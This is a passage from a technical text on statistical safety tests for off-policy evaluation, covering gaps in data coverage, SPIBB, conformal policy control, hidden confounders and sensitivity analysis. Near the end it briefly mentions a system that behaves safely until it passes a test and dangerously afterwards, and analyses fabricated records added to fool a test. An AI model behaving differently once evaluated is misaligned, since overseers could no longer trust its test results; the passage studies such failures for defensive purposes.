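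Gaps in the data are common because real decision makers follow rules. *DOLCE* (Tamano, 2025) lists eligibility criteria, safety constraints and clinical guidelines among the causes. These gaps are not random, because doctors mostly avoid a treatment where they expect it to do harm. The harm rate among patients who received a treatment is therefore a poor guide to how often it would harm the patients from whom it was withheld.

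### Why a missing action looks harmless

Suppose the doctor of the running example gave A with probability 0.8 and B with probability 0.2, as before, and the candidate gives A with probability 0.4, B with 0.4 and an untried treatment C with 0.2. A harms 2% of patients, B harms 3% and C harms 90%. The candidate's true risk is

0.4 × 0.02 + 0.4 × 0.03 + 0.2 × 0.90 = 0.20

The log contains only A, with weight 0.5, and B, with weight 2, so the expected estimate is 0.4 × 0.02 + 0.4 × 0.03 = 0.02. With 2,000 cases and delta at 0.05, the margin is 2 × 0.0274 = 0.055 and the expected upper bound is about 0.075, half the ceiling of 0.15. This unsafe candidate passes the test practically every time, and more data would only bring the bound closer to 0.02.

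The general result takes one line. In situation x, the expected weighted cost is the sum of π(k|x) × c(k, x) over the actions with β(k|x) > 0, so it falls short of the true value by

Σ π(k|x) × c(k, x), summed over the actions with β(k|x) = 0

If costs are never negative, neither is this shortfall, so the expected estimate is at most the true value. A lower bound on the expected estimate is then also a lower bound on the true value, but an upper bound may fall below the true value. Actions missing from the data therefore make a test too cautious if it relies on a lower bound on a benefit, and too permissive if it relies on an upper bound on a harm.

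The same log can produce either error, depending on what the user counts:

| | Counting patients harmed | Counting patients who stay well |
|---|---|---|
| True value | 0.20 | 0.80 |
| Expected estimate | 0.02 | 0.78 |
| Expected bound | Risk at most 0.075 | At least 0.725 stay well, so risk at most 0.275 |
| Result at a ceiling of 0.15 | Release | No solution |

Counting harms treats C as harming no one, while counting the patients who stay well treats it as harming everyone. Switching to the count of patients who stay well therefore protects users here, as it did with the floor on estimated probabilities, but the test would refuse this candidate even if C were the safest of the three treatments. Weighted importance sampling removes the protection because it divides by the sum of the weights, which raises the estimated share who stay well to 0.78 ÷ 0.8 = 0.975, far above the true 0.80.

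The selection step makes the problem worse, because an algorithm that searches for policies with little apparent harm will favour actions with no data. Sachdeva and colleagues prove that this can happen even with unlimited data. In their example, rewards lie between −1 and 0, and actions with no data receive 0 by default, which is the best possible reward. A good policy has a true value of −0.1 and a bad one has −0.7. If the bad policy takes actions with no data at least 60% of the time, the algorithm may choose it over the good one.

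Sachdeva and colleagues call that percentage the support divergence. It is the average probability that a policy gives to actions the log can't contain. In the doctor's case it is 0.2, so the average importance weight is 0.8 instead of 1. If harm scores lie between 0 and 1, adding the support divergence to the upper bound makes the bound valid again. The corrected bound here is 0.275, which matches the result of counting the patients who stay well.

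However, the average weight does not reveal a missing situation. If the log contains only adults and the hospital then uses the policy on children, the weights of the logged cases still average 1. To notice the gap, someone has to compare the new patients with those in the log.

### Thin coverage

An action can also be present but rare. The estimate is then unbiased, but it rests on a few cases with very large weights. The usual measure of this is the effective sample size, which *Lessons from Contextual Bandit Learning in a Customer Support Bot* (2019) explains as the number of full-information examples that the log provides about the candidate:

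effective sample size = (sum of the weights)² ÷ (sum of the squared weights)

If all weights are equal, the effective sample size equals the number of cases. For the original candidate, which gives A with probability 0.4 and B with probability 0.6, the weights are 0.5 and 3. The 2,000 weights add up to about 2,000 and their squares to about 4,000, so the effective sample size is about 2,000² / 4,000 = 1,000.

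Now suppose the doctor gave B to only one patient in a thousand. The log contains about two such patients, each with a weight of 600, and the effective sample size is about 6. Hoeffding's inequality gives a margin of about 16, so the exact test rejects every candidate of this kind, whether safe or unsafe. The t-test fails as it did with the log of 30 cases. If B harms 30% of patients, about 55% of logs will contain no harmed B patient, and the unsafe candidate will pass the t-test on those logs.

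The effective sample size does not show when an action is missing from the data altogether, because the formula uses only the weights of actions that were taken. For the candidate that uses the untried treatment C, the effective sample size is 1,280 out of 2,000, which looks reassuring even though the data contain no outcomes for C.

The data provide less coverage with each added decision in a sequence. For the original candidate, the average squared weight is 0.8 × 0.5² + 0.2 × 3² = 2. If a case involves H independent decisions of this kind, the average squared weight is 2ᴴ, so the effective sample size is roughly the number of cases divided by 2ᴴ. With ten decisions, 2,000 cases give an effective sample size of about two. *Using Options and Covariance Testing for Long Horizon Off-Policy Policy Evaluation* (2017) proves that the number of cases needed can grow at this rate, even with weighted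 importance sampling. *Low Variance Off-policy Evaluation with State-based Importance Sampling* (2022) offers a partial remedy that leaves states it classes as negligible out of the product of weights, so the user must trust that classification.

This problem can be severe in medical records. *Evaluating Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Observational Health Settings* (2018) compares importance sampling to selecting the patient histories that match the candidate's recommendations, and considers four such methods unreliable for treating sepsis. In *Confounding Masquerading as Improvement* (2026), a study of drugs against blood clots after a stroke, 44,894 patients gave an effective sample size of only 93.6. That is 0.21% of the patients, while the study cites 10% as a common minimum for trusting such estimates. The largest weight was 9.8 × 10¹⁴.

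Capping the largest values reduces the noise but, like the floor on estimated probabilities, is safe only for a lower bound on benefits. *High Confidence Off-Policy Evaluation* (Thomas, Theocharous and Ghavamzadeh, 2015) uses capping to bound a policy's reward from below. In its test, a car had to climb a hill within 20 steps, and performance was scored from 0 to 1. A weighted score could reach about 10⁹·⁴, but the largest among 100,000 attempts was 316. Hoeffding's inequality gave a lower bound of about −5.8 million, while the paper's capped method gave 0.154, close to the sample average of 0.191.

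In sequential problems, the log must also cover the situations that the candidate's actions lead to. The survey *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* (Steier, 2025) describes a coefficient that measures how poorly the log covers the states a policy would visit. The amount of data needed grows with this coefficient. If it is infinite, no algorithm can reliably improve on the old policy without further assumptions.

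### Copying the old policy where data are scarce

The simplest solution is to forbid the candidate from taking uncovered actions. If the doctor's candidate drops C and rescales the other probabilities, it gives A and B with probability 0.5 each and has a risk of 0.025. Sachdeva and colleagues point out that forbidding uncovered actions can rule out the best action for one patient even if the log shows it working in many similar patients. In their experiments, limiting support divergence worked particularly well. For a safety test, though, a limit of 0.05 still allows 5 percentage points of unseen harm.

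*Safe Policy Improvement with Baseline Bootstrapping* (Laroche, Trichelair and Tachet des Combes, 2017) extends the idea to actions that are rare in the data. Its algorithm, SPIBB, copies the old policy's probability for any action that occurs fewer than N times in a given state. It gives the remaining probability to whichever of the other actions has the highest estimated value. Suppose the doctor treated 2,000 patients, giving A with probability 0.79, B with 0.20 and C with 0.01, and N is 50. Only about 20 patients got C, so the new policy also gives C with probability 0.01 and puts the other 0.99 on whichever of A and B has the higher estimated value. An action the old policy never took keeps a probability of zero.

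Laroche and colleagues prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the new policy performs worse than the old one by no more than

(4V ÷ (1 − γ)) × √(2 ln(2 × S × A × 2ˢ ÷ δ) ÷ N) − estimated improvement

where V is the largest size a total reward can have, γ is the discount factor, and S and A are the numbers of states and actions. For a fixed V, this loss grows in proportion to the horizon 1/(1 − γ), whereas the data that importance sampling needs can grow exponentially.

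In practice the formula requires very large counts. Laroche and colleagues' first test used a grid of 25 states with four actions. For a grid that size, with γ at 0.95, V at 1 and δ at 0.05, N would have to be about 33 million to bring the first term down to 0.1. *Safe Policy Improvement with Soft Baseline Bootstrapping* (2019), a follow-up, used a threshold of 10 in its experiments. At that threshold the first term for the grid would be about 180, even though no policy can be worse than another by more than 2.

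The evidence that SPIBB is safe at practical thresholds is therefore experimental. Laroche and colleagues generated 100,000 data sets for each setting and compared the algorithms' average performance over the worst 1% of runs, where SPIBB did best. The competing algorithm based on importance sampling performed best with its allowed failure probability set to 0.9, which is too high for a meaningful safety guarantee. A looser version of SPIBB is also allowed to reduce the probability of rare actions that look bad. No theorem guarantees its safety, but it was even safer in the experiments.

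SPIBB relies on other assumptions instead of coverage. The user must know the old policy, the recorded state must contain everything that affects what happens next, and the old policy must be acceptable, since the theorem only compares the new policy with it. *Multi-Objective SPIBB* (2021), a Seldonian version that handles several objectives, also assumes that a single known policy produced the data.

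### Conformal policy control

SPIBB sets how far to depart from the old policy separately for each action. *Conformal Policy Control* (Prinster, Fannjiang and colleagues, 2026) uses a single cap for the whole policy. The method starts with a policy known to be safe and an untested optimised policy. For each action, it takes the smaller of the optimised policy's probability and the cap times the safe policy's probability, then rescales the results to add up to 1. The resulting policy matches the safe policy when the cap is low and the optimised policy when it is high.

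If the doctor's old policy is the safe one, the original candidate is the optimised one and B harms 30% of patients, the cap has this effect:

| Cap | Probability of A | Probability of B | True risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.80 | 0.20 | 0.076 |
| 1 | 0.67 | 0.33 | 0.113 |
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.160 |
| 3 | 0.40 | 0.60 | 0.188 |

The ordinary safety test can only accept or reject the full candidate, but with a ceiling of 0.15, a cap of about 1.7 would allow part of the change. Any cap gives zero probability to an action that the safe policy never takes, so it excludes the untried treatment C.

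The algorithm uses the safe policy's records to choose the cap. It starts with the lowest cap and works upwards. At each step it reweights the records to estimate the harm of the capped policy, and adds one imaginary case with the worst possible outcome as a precaution. It stops when the result exceeds the ceiling and keeps the last cap that passed.

A language model has too many possible replies for anyone to compute the rescaling, so Prinster and colleagues use rejection sampling. The system draws an action from one of the two policies and accepts it with a probability chosen so that accepted actions have the right mixture. With a cap of 1, for example, the doctor's system could draw from the optimised policy, accept every A and accept each B with probability one third. Accepted draws would then contain, on average, two As for every B, as in the table.

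This guarantee is weaker than the safety test's because it limits average harm over possible calibration data, not how often the algorithm returns an unsafe policy. If four data sets in five led to a policy with a risk of 0.10 and the fifth led to one with a risk of 0.35, the average would meet a ceiling of 0.15, even though 20% of the returned policies would be unsafe. The theorem also allows the average to exceed the ceiling if the chosen cap is sensitive to single records. With the same ceiling and harm scores of up to 1, if swapping one record typically changed the cap by 10%, the average could exceed the ceiling by up to 0.085. The proof uses exact weights that require too much computation, so the experiments used approximations.

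Prinster and colleagues tested policy control on two main tasks. In the first, an algorithm chose which records to learn from in three data sets, under an artificial constraint. The method kept violations at the target of 20% while prediction error fell. In the second, a small language model proposed sequences in a simulated version of protein design. Without control, the share of infeasible proposals rose above 80%. Control kept the share near the chosen level, and tolerances above 60% led to slightly better designs, probably because the system wasted fewer trials. These results support using the method to guide exploration, but an infeasible sequence only wastes a trial, and a hospital would not accept a tolerance anywhere near 60%.

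Two of the method's assumptions are especially demanding. The environment must be stationary, so that only the policy changes between calibration and deployment, and the starting policy's true risk must be at or below the ceiling. If it is higher, the method has no safe policy to fall back on.

### Reporting a range instead of a number

Evaluating actions the data do not cover requires extrapolation. Filling the gap with a model's predictions gives a single estimate, but its error equals the model's error on the uncovered cases, where there are no outcomes to check it against. Tamano's method uses each person's earlier circumstances. A patient who is ineligible for a drug today may have resembled, last month, others who later received it. The method works if the outcome model's error is the same for eligible and ineligible patients with the same earlier record and treatment. This can't be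 checked from the log, which has no outcomes for ineligible patients under that treatment.

*Off-policy evaluation beyond overlap* (Khan, Saveski and Ugander, 2024) instead reports the full range of values that remain possible. It estimates the covered part of a policy's value in the usual way and puts limits on the rest. If the only assumption is that harm lies between 0 and 1, the doctor's candidate has a risk between 0.02 and 0.22, before any margin for sampling error. This range contains the true risk of 0.20 but extends above the ceiling, so a cautious user would refuse the candidate.

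A smoothness assumption can narrow the range of possible outcomes. Khan and colleagues assume that the average outcome of an action differs between two situations by at most L times the distance between them. Suppose doctors gave treatment C to patients up to the age of 70, and it harmed 6% of those aged 70. If the harm rate can change by at most one percentage point per year of age, C harms between 0% and 16% of 80-year-olds. If it can change by two points per year, the upper limit is 26%. Each patient covered by the data gives an upper and a lower limit, and the tightest limits apply. The proof that the range is correct holds only for large samples, and the data can't be used to determine the correct L for the uncovered region. The assumption compares the same action across situations, so it can't narrow the range for a treatment that nobody has ever received.

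Extrapolation is unavoidable if the old policy was deterministic, because every propensity is then 0 or 1. Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2021), in *Safe Policy Learning through Extrapolation*, studied a scoring system that advises judges in Dane County, Wisconsin, on releasing people before trial. The system uses fixed rules. For example, it flags a risk of violent crime when a person's points for factors such as age and past convictions total four or more. An experiment randomised whether the judge saw the scores, but not the scores themselves.

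Ben-Michael and colleagues choose the rule that has the best worst-case result across all outcome models that fit the data and the assumed restrictions. The existing rule is always an option, so the method changes it only where the evidence is strong enough. With 1,891 cases, 109 of which led to a new violent offence, the evidence supported little change. The method could safely classify more people as lower risk if users gave violent offences a low enough weight, but it kept the existing rule when the weight was high. It also kept the existing bail recommendations, because the data were too noisy to justify a change.

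### Collecting data that cover the candidate

The most direct remedy is to randomise among the relevant actions while recording the log. Douglas, Persson and Provost (2026), in *Logging Policy Design for Off-Policy Evaluation*, work out which probabilities make the later estimate most accurate. If the designer knows nothing about the candidate or the outcomes, choosing uniformly among all actions gives the best protection against the worst case. If the designer knows both, each action's probability should be proportional to

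candidate's probability × √(probability of the outcome being counted)

In a simulation with 10,000 possible recommendations, 1,000 records from a log focused on promising items gave as accurate an estimate as 100,000 records of items chosen uniformly at random. But the focused log had zero probability of including any item outside its top ten. Douglas and colleagues can accept a small bias from such gaps because they minimise average squared error, but the same bias is not acceptable in an upper bound on harm.

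Their application counts clicks, so collecting the most informative log also means showing people more of what they like. When the outcome is harm, the same formula exposes patients to more of what harms them. For the candidate that gives C with probability 0.2, the formula would assign C to 60% of patients, and about 55% of all patients would be harmed, compared with 20% under the candidate.

A hospital could randomise more cautiously and give C to 2% of patients. Of 2,000 patients, about 40 would get C and 36 of those would be harmed, more than enough for the test to reject the candidate. If C were as safe as B, with a harm rate of 3%, its weight of 10 would make the margin so wide that the test would need about 9,700 patients to approve the candidate even half the time. About 195 of them would have to take the untried treatment.

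## Hidden causes of both actions and outcomes

Randomising treatments while recording a log also keeps the doctor's private impressions of a patient from influencing the choice of treatment, because a coin decides who gets treatment B. In ordinary records, those impressions often influence the choice. A doctor may notice that a patient looks frail and avoid treatment B for that reason, without recording the frailty. Frailty is then a confounder, an unrecorded factor that influences both the action and the outcome.

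In a survey of the field, *Unifying Causal Reinforcement Learning*, da Costa Cunha, Liu and colleagues (2025) express the problem as a difference between two averages. Write u for the hidden factor and c(k, x, u) for the average cost of action k in situation x when the factor has that value. The log shows the average cost among the patients who got the action:

Σᵤ c(k, x, u) × P(u | x, k)

A policy that ignores u gives the action to all kinds of patients, so its average cost is

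Σᵤ c(k, x, u) × P(u | x)

The two averages are equal if the behaviour policy's choice does not depend on u. Otherwise they can be far apart.

### A log that hides a dangerous treatment

In the running example, the doctor again gives B to 20% of patients. Half the patients are severely ill, but the log does not record severity. The doctor gives B to 40% of the mild patients and to none of the severe ones. B harms 2% of mild patients and 58% of severe ones, while A harms 2% of everyone.

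The candidate can use only recorded information, so it gives B with probability 0.6 to every patient. B would then harm 0.5 × 0.02 + 0.5 × 0.58 = 30% of those who get it, and the candidate's risk is 0.4 × 0.02 + 0.6 × 0.30 = 0.188. But every patient who got B in the log had a mild case, and only 2% of them were harmed, so the expected estimate of the candidate's risk is 0.02. Adding the margin of 0.082 gives a bound of 0.102, and the algorithm releases this unsafe candidate practically every time.

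The data pass the earlier checks. The recorded propensity of 0.2 is correct as an average over all patients, the importance weights average 1, and the effective sample size is 1,000. The data seem to cover both treatments because the log omits severity, which would show that no severe patient ever got B.

Confounding also makes it dangerous to imitate the old policy. The doctor harms 2% of patients, but a program that copied the doctor's recorded frequencies by giving B to a random 20% would harm 7.6%, because it would give B to severe patients too. Returning "No Solution Found" is therefore safe here only if the doctor keeps choosing the treatments.

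Hidden factors can also make a good treatment look bad. In an example from da Costa Cunha and colleagues, doctors choose aggressive treatment when they sense that a patient is in serious trouble, so the treatment is associated with poor outcomes even if it helps. That error only leads the user to reject a useful policy. The more dangerous error is approving a harmful one. A safety test can make this error when doctors, as good doctors try to do, keep a treatment from the patients it would harm, because the treatment then looks safer than it is.

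### Two worlds with the same log

In a second world, severity makes no difference. B harms 2% of all patients, and the doctor gives it to a random 20% of them. In both worlds, 80% of the records show treatment A, 20% show B, and 2% of each group came to harm. The two worlds produce the same logs with the same probabilities, but the candidate's risk is 0.188 in the first and 0.02 in the second.

As with arbitrary future change, a test that uses only the log can't distinguish the two worlds, although here the missing information is about the past. The test therefore rejects the candidate just as often in the second world, where the candidate is safe, as in the first. For this reason, Kallus and Zhou (2018), in *Confounding-Robust Policy Improvement*, call the assumption of no hidden confounders "fundamentally unverifiable".

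Data from outside the log, such as a randomised trial that gave B to some severe patients, can separate the two worlds. *Hidden yet quantifiable* (De Bartolomeis, Abad and colleagues, 2023) uses such trials to detect confounding above a chosen strength and to estimate a lower bound on its strength, but a safety test needs an upper bound.

### Hormone therapy and intensive care

In the best-known medical case, recounted by Kallus and Zhou, early observational studies suggested that hormone replacement therapy protected women against coronary heart disease, and doctors increasingly prescribed it for prevention. The Women's Health Initiative then ran an observational study and a randomised trial in parallel. The observational study suggested that the therapy cut heart disease by 40% to 50%, but in the trial, heart disease was so much more common among the women on hormones that the researchers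 stopped that part early. Prescriptions later fell by 80%.

*Unmasking Toxic Mimicry in Medical Offline Reinforcement Learning for ICU Sepsis Management* (Ren and Liao, 2026) examines a more recent case, involving a policy learned from intensive-care records of patients with sepsis. Guidelines recommend more support as lactate, a sign of poor circulation, rises. But staff also reduce drugs when a dying patient moves to comfort care, and the records don't identify these patients. High lactate can therefore coincide with falling doses.

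Ren and Liao trained one model to imitate the recorded doses and another with several safeguards, including hiding past doses from it. They then set each patient's lactate to 15 different levels, changing nothing else. As lactate rose, the safeguarded model steadily increased treatment, by about 10% in all, while the imitator cut it by about 15% at moderate to high levels. A standard off-policy evaluation nevertheless scored the imitator slightly higher, at 65.29 ± 1.10 against 63.43 ± 0.84. These ranges just overlap, so the ranking is uncertain, but the evaluation did not reveal the problem. The records are also not enough to confirm that comfort care is the cause. Ren and Liao recognised the pattern because they knew the guidelines, which are not part of the log.

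### Limiting the influence of the hidden factor

Sensitivity analysis replaces the assumption of no confounding with a limit on its strength. The usual limit applies to odds, meaning the probability that the doctor gives a treatment divided by the probability that the doctor doesn't. The user picks a number Γ (gamma) of at least 1 and assumes that, among patients with the same record, the hidden factor multiplies or divides these odds by at most Γ:

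1/Γ ≤ odds of the action given the record and the hidden factor ÷ odds given the record alone ≤ Γ

If Γ is 1, the hidden factor has no influence and the doctor gives B to every patient with probability 20%, which is odds of 0.25. If Γ is 2, the odds for any one patient can lie between 0.125 and 0.5, so the doctor's probability of giving B can be from 11% to 33%.

This limits how wrong an importance weight can be. According to *Model-Free and Model-Based Policy Evaluation when Causality is Uncertain* (2022), if β is the recorded propensity, the true weight equals the recorded weight times a factor between

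β + (1 − β)/Γ and β + (1 − β) × Γ

With Γ at 2, B's weight of 3 could be anything from 1.8 to 5.4, and A's weight of 0.5 could be anything from 0.45 to 0.6. The user gives every harmed patient the largest weight allowed to get the worst case. The log should contain 32 harmed patients who got A and 8 who got B, so the worst-case estimate is (32 × 0.6 + 8 × 5.4) ÷ 2,000 = 0.031. This estimate corresponds to a doctor who gave B to only one in nine of the patients B would have harmed.

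If the true confounding is within the limit, the expected value of this estimate is at least the true risk. Hoeffding's inequality then gives a valid bound, with a wider margin because the largest weight has grown.

| Γ | Doctor's probability of giving B to any one patient | Expected worst-case estimate | Expected bound, 2,000 cases | Expected bound, 200,000 cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 0.020 | 0.102, release | 0.028, release |
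| 1.5 | 14% to 27% | 0.026 | 0.141, release | 0.037, release |
| 2 | 11% to 33% | 0.031 | 0.179, no solution | 0.046, release |
| 5 | 5% to 56% | 0.065 | 0.410, no solution | 0.099, release |
| 8 | 3% to 67% | 0.098 | 0.640, no solution | 0.153, no solution |

More data shrink the margin but not the worst-case estimate, which depends only on Γ and the pattern in the log.

The value of Γ at which a conclusion stops holding is called the design sensitivity. With unlimited data, the worst-case estimate for this candidate reaches the ceiling of 0.15 at a Γ of 12.6, which would let the doctor's probability of giving B range from 2% to 76%. The candidate is unsafe despite this high design sensitivity, because the doctor never gives B to severe patients. Their odds of getting it are zero, and no finite Γ allows for that. Strict rules of this kind are common in medicine, so a high design sensitivity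 is reassuring only if someone who knows how the doctor decides can rule out such a rule. The user needs the same kind of outside knowledge to choose Γ.

Kallus and Zhou use this limit to choose a policy as well as to test one. Their method looks for the policy with the best worst-case improvement over a baseline, such as current care. They prove that if the confounding is within the limit, the chosen policy is no worse than the baseline, apart from an error that vanishes as the data grow. In a partly simulated case study, they learned policies from the observational data on hormone therapy and evaluated them on the trial. Ordinary methods led to harm, while theirs could improve on the baseline.

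### Simulated sepsis and autism care

When a case involves several decisions, even weak confounding can overwhelm the estimate. *Off-policy Policy Evaluation For Sequential Decisions Under Unobserved Confounding* (Namkoong, Keramati and colleagues, 2020) gives an example in which treatment has no effect. Half the patients have good hidden prospects and do well, and the other half do badly. At each decision, doctors are slightly more likely to treat the patients with good prospects.

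With Γ at 2, the doctors treat about 59% of the patients with good prospects at each step and 41% of those with poor prospects. After ten decisions, a patient with good prospects is 32 times as likely as one with poor prospects to have received the treatment every time. Even with infinite data, 97% of the always-treated patients in the log would therefore have done well, although the true success rate of always treating is 50%.

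Namkoong and colleagues therefore assume that confounding affects only one decision, at a known step. They argue this is realistic when an expert makes a first judgement and a team then follows standard protocols. In sepsis, for instance, undiagnosed heart failure may affect how soon doctors give antibiotics, while later treatment follows recorded vital signs.

Their Γ limits the odds ratio between any two patients with the same record, whereas the earlier Γ limits it between one patient and the average. With two equal groups and an overall treatment rate of 20%, a Γ of 2 allows a doctor to treat 25% of one group and 15% of the other under their definition, compared with 29% and 11% under the earlier one.

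They also compare two ways of finding the worst case. The naive bound multiplies bad outcomes by Γ and divides good ones by Γ, which makes it much looser than necessary when good outcomes are common. Suppose half the patients got antibiotics and 90% of those survived. With Γ at 2, the naive lower bound on survival if everyone got antibiotics is 45%. The second method keeps the observed 90% for the treated half and bounds only the other half. Their odds of survival with antibiotics could be as low as 4.5:1, half the treated patients' 9:1. That is a survival rate of 82%, so overall survival is at least 86%. With many recorded measurements, the method finds this worst case by fitting a prediction model that penalises predictions Γ times as heavily when they are too high.

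In their first experiment, Namkoong and colleagues used a simulator of sepsis care that ran for up to five steps and scored discharge as 1 and death as −1. They compared policies that differed only in whether antibiotics were given at the start. In the more confounded version, with a true Γ of 5, simulated doctors gave antibiotics to 69% of the patients with better hidden prospects and to 31% of the rest. The tighter method supported the conclusion that giving antibiotics was better for any assumed Γ up to 5.6. The naive bound stopped supporting it at 1.75, far below the true value.

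The second experiment simulated two kinds of help for children with autism who speak very little, language therapy and a speech-generating device. The confounded decision came at week 12, when clinicians chose which of the children in therapy should also get a device. In one version, a policy of starting with therapy and adding the device for slow responders was worse than using the device throughout, but standard evaluation ranked it higher. The tighter bound showed that a Γ of 2 could explain this apparent advantage. When the policy was better and nothing confounded the data, the tighter bound supported it up to a Γ of 2.78, and the naive bound up to 1.32.

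These results show how much a careful worst-case analysis can improve on a crude one, but not how strong confounding is in real hospitals, because the experimenters built the simulated confounding to satisfy their own model. The bound is also proven only for large samples, and the method can't handle the optimisation problem that arises with even two to five confounded decisions.

Other researchers allow confounding at every step but restrict it in different ways. *Confounding-Robust Policy Evaluation in Infinite-Horizon Reinforcement Learning* (2020) derives Γ-type bounds for problems with no fixed end, assuming that the environment draws the hidden factor afresh at each step. A patient's undiagnosed heart failure would break that assumption because it persists from one step to the next. *Robust Counterfactual Policy Optimisation via Nondeterministic Causal Models* (2026) places an odds-ratio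 limit on the hidden factor's effect on what happens next, rather than on its effect on the doctor's choices.

### Bounds without a limit on confounding

A user who can't defend any value of Γ can assume the worst about every action that the behaviour policy did not take. In the doctor's case, 20% of patients got B and 2% of them came to harm. If B would have harmed every other patient, its harm rate would be 0.2 × 0.02 + 0.8 × 1 = 0.804. The same calculation for A gives 0.216, so the candidate's risk is at most 0.4 × 0.216 + 0.6 × 0.804 = 0.569. This bound covers the true risk of 0.188, but it's so high that the candidate would fail the test in both worlds.

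*Confounding Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Zhang and Bareinboim, 2025) builds the same idea into a neural network that learns from a demonstrator's play. The network updates the value of the demonstrator's action in the usual way, and for every other action it assumes the lowest possible reward followed by the worst next state. The underlying bound on the best policy's value requires rewards with known limits and, again, hidden influences that are fresh at each step.

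They tested it on twelve Atari games, hiding part of the screen from the learner but not from the demonstrator. In Pong, the demonstrator hits the ball to the centre only when the opponent is stuck in a corner. With the opponent hidden, shots to the centre look better than they are. On a scale where 0 is random play and 1 is the demonstrator's score, the new method averaged 1.04 and the standard networks between 0.09 and 0.13.

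Confounding explains only part of this gap. One of the standard networks learned by playing the masked games itself, so its data had no confounding, and it still averaged only 0.13 after a million steps. Li and colleagues note that it usually began to improve after three million. The new method also updates every action at each step, which probably helps it learn faster. Li and colleagues used the games to measure how well the policies played, not whether the bounds held.

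### Proxies, instruments and mediators

Some logs contain other variables that reveal the effect of a hidden factor. Methods that use these variables can estimate a policy's value instead of only bounding it, but each needs new assumptions about how the variables relate. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes three kinds of these methods.

A proxy is a recorded sign of the hidden factor, such as a nurse's note that suggests how severe the illness is. Proxy methods usually need two types, one related to the choice of treatment and one related to the outcome. The survey reports a test in a sepsis simulator where the doctor knew whether each patient had diabetes but the log recorded it only partially. Earlier and current clinical observations served as the proxies. The method ranked policies correctly in 82% to 100% of cases where ordinary estimators failed. The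 method depends on the proxies carrying enough information about the hidden factor.

An instrument influences the action but affects the outcome only through that action. The survey's example is travel time to a specialist hospital for newborns who may need intensive care. When there are two treatments and the instrument takes two values, the estimated effect is the difference in outcomes between the instrument's two values divided by the difference in how often patients got the treatment. This method models the hidden factor as an addition to the outcome, so the treatment must have the same effect whatever the factor is.

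In the running example that assumption is false. Suppose staffing leads the doctor to give B to 40% of mild patients on weekdays and 20% at weekends, but never to severe patients. Harm is 2% on both weekdays and weekends, so the estimated extra harm from B is zero, but B actually harms 28 more patients in every hundred than A. Staffing is a valid instrument here, but it never changes the treatment of severe patients, who are the ones at risk.

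A mediator is a recorded step through which the action has its effect. *Off-Policy Confidence Interval Estimation with Confounded Markov Decision Process* (Shi, Zhu and colleagues, 2022) studies a ride-hailing company that decides whether to offer customers a discount programme. Staff sometimes step in during storms or concerts, which the log doesn't record. The mediator is the final discount on the ride. The method estimates how the offer changes the discount and how the discount changes behaviour, then combines the two. It produces large-sample confidence intervals, which a safety test could use. In the paper's simulation, the bias of a standard estimator did not shrink with more data.

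The method requires that the offer works only through the discount and that no hidden factor influences the discount directly. Shi and colleagues suggest drug dosage as a medical mediator, because age, weight and clinical condition determine the dose once a doctor has chosen the treatment. A nurse who quietly lowers the dose for patients who look frail would violate the second requirement.

The economics survey compares all three approaches in a simulation of shop discounts. The ordinary estimator's bias grew with the strength of confounding, while the others' bias stayed low or vanished. However, the simulation satisfies every method's assumptions at once, so it tests the methods' logic but not how often real data would meet those assumptions.

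### Combining several sources of data

One hospital's log may lack the instruments or proxies these methods need, while another's has them. *Transportable Offline Reinforcement Learning in Presence of Unmeasured Confounding* (Liao, Ren and Yang, 2026) combines confounded data from several sources to learn a policy for a different target population. The user draws a causal diagram and marks where each source may differ from the target. The method then uses instruments and proxies from whichever source has them, and chooses the policy with the best worst-case value over the possibilities consistent with the data.

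Their high-probability guarantee holds for finite samples, which is rare in work on confounding. It limits how far the policy falls short of the best available one, so it would need some adapting to enforce a ceiling on harm. It also needs more assumptions than the methods it combines. The diagram must be right, the proxies must be informative enough to determine the hidden quantities, and for multi-step problems the analysis assumes that state transitions take a particular form.

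### Factors that the log records but the policy cannot use

A related problem arises when the log does record the factor but the policy can't use it. A hospital may have past data on patients' incomes, for example, but not be allowed to feed them to a decision tool. Kim, Santacatterina and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning Under Runtime Confounding*, point out that analysts often delete such variables before the evaluation, which turns a recorded factor into a hidden one. They keep it in the propensity instead:

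importance weight = candidate's probability given the usable variables ÷ behaviour policy's probability given all recorded variables

The difference can determine whether a candidate passes a safety test. In the earlier example, an unsafe candidate passed when the doctor gave B to 35% of mild patients and 5% of severe ones but the log recorded a probability of 0.2 for everyone. An analyst who deletes severity from a correct log creates the same error. Keeping severity in the propensities avoids the error, but it makes the weights larger, so the test needs much more data to approve even a safe candidate.

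In simulations with 8,000 cases of five decisions each, as confounding grew stronger, 95% intervals computed without accounting for the deleted variables contained the true value far less than 95% of the time. The corrected method's coverage stayed much closer to 95%, although it fell short in some settings even without confounding. In a simulator of Alzheimer's disease, the two methods learned policies that performed about equally well. Giving the policy access to one withheld variable, the disease subtype, clearly improved the results, while the other five made almost no difference.

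Kim and colleagues assume that the log contains every factor that influenced both the treatment and the outcome. Their correction can recover the severity of a patient's illness if an analyst deleted it, but not if the doctor never recorded it.

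## Adversaries and tests that influence what they measure

A confounder can make a safety test give the wrong result without anyone intending it. Other failures involve someone or something that responds to the test. An attacker can falsify the test data or control the order in which cases arrive. A system can behave safely until it passes the test and dangerously afterwards. Even an honest analyst can invalidate a test by adjusting the candidate and retesting it on the same data.

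### Fabricated records

Ozisik and Thomas worked out how much an attacker could achieve by adding fabricated cases to the held-out data. The attacker knows the data, both policies and every detail of the test, and wants the test to release a candidate that is worse than the behaviour policy. The test they analysed counts benefits instead of harms. It computes a lower bound on the candidate's performance, on a scale from 0 to 1, and releases the candidate if the bound reaches the behaviour policy's performance.

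They call a test α-secure against k fabricated cases if its failure rate stays below delta once the user raises the pass mark by α. The most damaging fabricated case combines the largest possible importance weight with a perfect outcome. For ordinary importance sampling with Hoeffding's inequality, it is therefore enough to set α to

w × [√(ln(1/δ) ÷ 2n) − √(ln(1/δ) ÷ 2(n + k)) + k ÷ (n + k)]

where w is the largest possible weight and n is the number of genuine cases. The last term is the push that the fabricated cases give to the average. The other two reflect the slightly narrower margin of a larger log. In the doctor's example, where w is 3 and n is 2,000, 20 fabricated cases can raise the bound by at most 0.03. With ten decisions per case and a largest weight of 59,049, they could raise it by up to 593. No candidate can score above 1, so no useful pass mark would protect the user.

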